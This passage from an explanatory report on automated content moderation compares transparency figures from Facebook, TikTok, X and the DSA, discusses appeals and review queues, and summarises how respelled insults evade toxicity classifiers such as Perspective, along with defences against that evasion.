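The ranges allow for rounding. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts, few of which break a rule. On such a sample, a system can miss almost half of the violations and still be nearly 100% accurate. TikTok's figures fit a sample made up almost entirely of violations, perhaps because it drew on content its moderators had already examined. Recall measured on such a sample is weak evidence of how well a system detects abuse that nobody noticed. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one sample, but they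 could be averages across countries.

So Facebook's 52% doesn't show that its filters are worse than TikTok's. TikTok's reported accuracy also fell sharply, from 99.2% in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025) to the 91.8% in the table for the second half. A change in what the company measured is a more likely explanation than a tenfold rise in errors.

The public database can't be used to determine how much moderation is automated either. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automation, but Trujillo and colleagues found that neither had marked any database entry as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as manual, although it had acted on almost all of the content the day it appeared.

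Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) is more useful because it gives separate figures for each policy. These EU figures cover ordinary content, such as posts and comments, in the first half of 2025. Advertisements and marketplace listings have their own tables.

| Policy | Items removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
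| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
| Adult nudity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.68 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All policies | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35% |

Facebook made 81% of its removals automatically, but that figure mostly reflects spam and nudity. Across the three policies closest to toxicity, only a quarter of removals were automatic. Appeals over abuse also succeeded less often than average, which could mean fewer mistakes, or only that reviewers tend to confirm one another's judgements about insults. The report doesn't separate appeals against automated decisions from the rest.

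For automated decisions, Meta reports an overturn rate, the share of automatically actioned items that it later restored. On Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian posts to 24.7% for Maltese posts, with English at 10.7%. Differences in how readily people appeal may explain part of this range, because the rate usually excludes errors that nobody contests.

Across all platforms, users have appealed 165 million decisions under the DSA and won 30% of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That 30% isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions, since people mostly contest the ones they think are wrong.

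Independent reviewers also see the opposite error, though the same caution applies to their findings. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes that users could bring to the centre under the DSA. The centre's reviewers judged 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and found that 70% broke the platform's own rules. They also judged 77 posts that platforms had removed as hate speech, and disagreed with 45% of the removals. The centre's decisions don't bind the platforms, and the figures don't distinguish a filter's mistakes from a moderator's.

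Another common statistic is the share of removals that happen before any user complains. TikTok put this at 96.3% in a report on hate speech, according to Social Media Today. The figure covers only removed content, so abuse that a filter misses and nobody removes doesn't lower it.

### Changes in what platforms remove automatically

Since January 2025, Meta has tried to reduce wrongful removals by searching proactively only for the most serious violations, such as child exploitation and terrorism, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The number of Facebook posts removed as hateful fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. Facebook still automatically removed about 453,000 items for hateful conduct in the EU during the first half of 2025.

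Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%. Some of that fall would have happened without better judgement, because a company that removes less also removes less by mistake. Precision is a fairer measure, although it doesn't count the abuse that stays up. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for all removals worldwide.

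Evidence conflicts on whether abuse increased after Meta reduced content moderation. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study of comments aimed at American lawmakers, in which expressions of hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that violating content stayed about as common as before in most categories. It recorded an increase in bullying on Facebook but attributes this largely to changes in how reviewers label samples. Both accounts could be right, because comments to politicians are a tiny and unusual share of all comments.

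After Elon Musk bought X in 2022, the company changed its penalties for hateful posts more than its rules, and began to reduce the posts' reach instead of removing them. According to Stray, suspensions for hate speech fell from 104,565 in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024. X says posts it labels get 81% less reach. An outside study that used Perspective API to find toxic posts recorded about 50% more hate speech after the purchase, and 70% more likes on hateful posts. Respelled abuse complicates all such counts, because outsiders search with the same keyword lists and classifiers that evaders try to defeat.

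Meta's next step is to move gradually to large language models. It expects them to reduce the need for human review where the work is easy to automate, leaving people the most sensitive and difficult cases. In one test, the models were better than both Meta's existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. This result is encouraging for scam detection, but it doesn't show how well the models detect respelled insults or coded hostility.

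### Sorting comments for people to review

A classifier that is too inaccurate to remove comments automatically can still be accurate enough to select comments for human review. On unaltered Wikipedia comments, the BERT model of Kurita and colleagues flagged about 75 harmless comments for every 91 toxic ones, and it caught 91% of the toxic comments. Automatically removing every flagged comment would be wrong 45% of the time. A moderator reviewing the flagged comments would find that more than half were toxic, compared with 9.5% of the whole collection.

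A platform can combine automatic removal with human review by setting two thresholds. Suppose it removes comments that score above 0.8 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.8 to a moderator. Of the nine altered insults in the 2018 test of Perspective, the filter would remove three, send five to the moderator and let one through. Of the five harmless sentences with a swear word, it would remove three and send two to the moderator, who could approve them. When Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces and added "love", all nine insults scored below 0.4, so none would reach a moderator.

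This weakness affects any queue that ranks comments by score. Meta's systems choose content for review based on how severe it is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Disguising a comment lowers its estimated likelihood of breaking a rule, and perhaps its estimated severity, but not how fast it spreads. User reports are another safeguard, because an insult has to be legible to hurt its target, who can then report it.

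Meta also describes a pre-launch test that would suit the problem of evasion. A new filter runs on live content but only records what it would have done, and people then check those decisions. The test covers the spellings people are using at the time, which an old dataset can't. Checking only the posts the filter would have removed would reveal false alarms but no misses, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the rest.

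### Looking at accounts as well as comments

Adaptive attacks need many attempts. ToxicTrap used about 48 submissions per comment and TextFooler over 300 against Perspective. A platform could interrupt these attempts by limiting how fast an account can post, as Meta does, or by counting the account's rejected comments, even if it never recognised the final version as toxic. Neither measure helps if the attacker practises on another classifier first.

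Counting flags per account also makes a weak filter more effective against repeat offenders. Suppose a platform reviews any account with at least three flags in ten comments. BERT flagged about 60% of toxic comments under the fixed alterations, so if each comment is an independent trial, nearly 99% of accounts that post ten disguised insults would be reviewed. But BERT also flagged about 8% of harmless comments, and at that rate about 4% of accounts that post only harmless comments would be reviewed. Since most accounts are harmless, harmless accounts could easily outnumber abusive ones among those reviewed.

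It is also unrealistic to assume that a filter's errors are independent. Someone who finds a spelling that evades the filter will reuse it and get few flags. Someone who swears among friends or often writes about being gay will be wrongly flagged repeatedly, so wrongful penalties would be concentrated on the same people.

Account penalties are already hard to contest. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150. Its reviewers overturned 35% of the suspensions for which they had that content. In the other cases it decided, it ruled for the user by default, without seeing the account's posts. A count of flags is easier to defend as a reason for human review of an account than as a reason to close it.

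### Arguments over how far to rely on filters

One argument for automation is volume. Meta reports hundreds of billions of new items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and about 40,000 people work on safety and security there. If the total were 200 billion, each of them would have to check nearly 80,000 items every working day. People can't read everything first, so a program has to choose what they see. Supporters can also argue that filters are useful even when some users evade them. Kurita and colleagues describe the aim as making toxic comments difficult enough to post that users are discouraged, and a filter that stops 60% of disguised insults does make them harder to post.

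York and McSherry expect companies to keep using automation, and they see a benefit in sparing moderators some disturbing material. But they object to systems that make decisions without human involvement or scrutiny. They want automation to help moderators instead of replacing them, and they ask companies to disclose when they use it and to audit it for bias. They also want people to decide appeals promptly, and they oppose laws that would in effect require automated moderation.

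Telling a writer that a filter removed a comment also tells an evader which version failed. The risk seems modest, because learning whether a comment was removed is far less informative than seeing the classifier's score, and writers can usually discover a removal anyway. Quietly demoting a comment would reveal less, but the EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge demotions too.

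Groups that represent the targets of abuse worry more about what stays online. In October 2026, CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. CyberWell thinks language models could help platforms enforce their rules at scale, but warns that they may miss coded language and hatred presented as a joke or behind a disclaimer. One of its examples is an AI-generated video celebrating the Holocaust, whose caption uses a juice-box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Unlike most algospeak that people use to discuss banned subjects, this code is an attack, and correcting the spelling would not reveal it.

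CyberWell also complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings, and it points to abuse in usernames and audio, which a comment-only filter would not check. Like EFF, it wants human oversight, so the two differ mainly over which error deserves more attention. This matters in practice because the same reviewers handle both kinds of error. In six months, Facebook users in the EU filed 2.25 million appeals against removed posts and 1.94 million complaints about posts left up.
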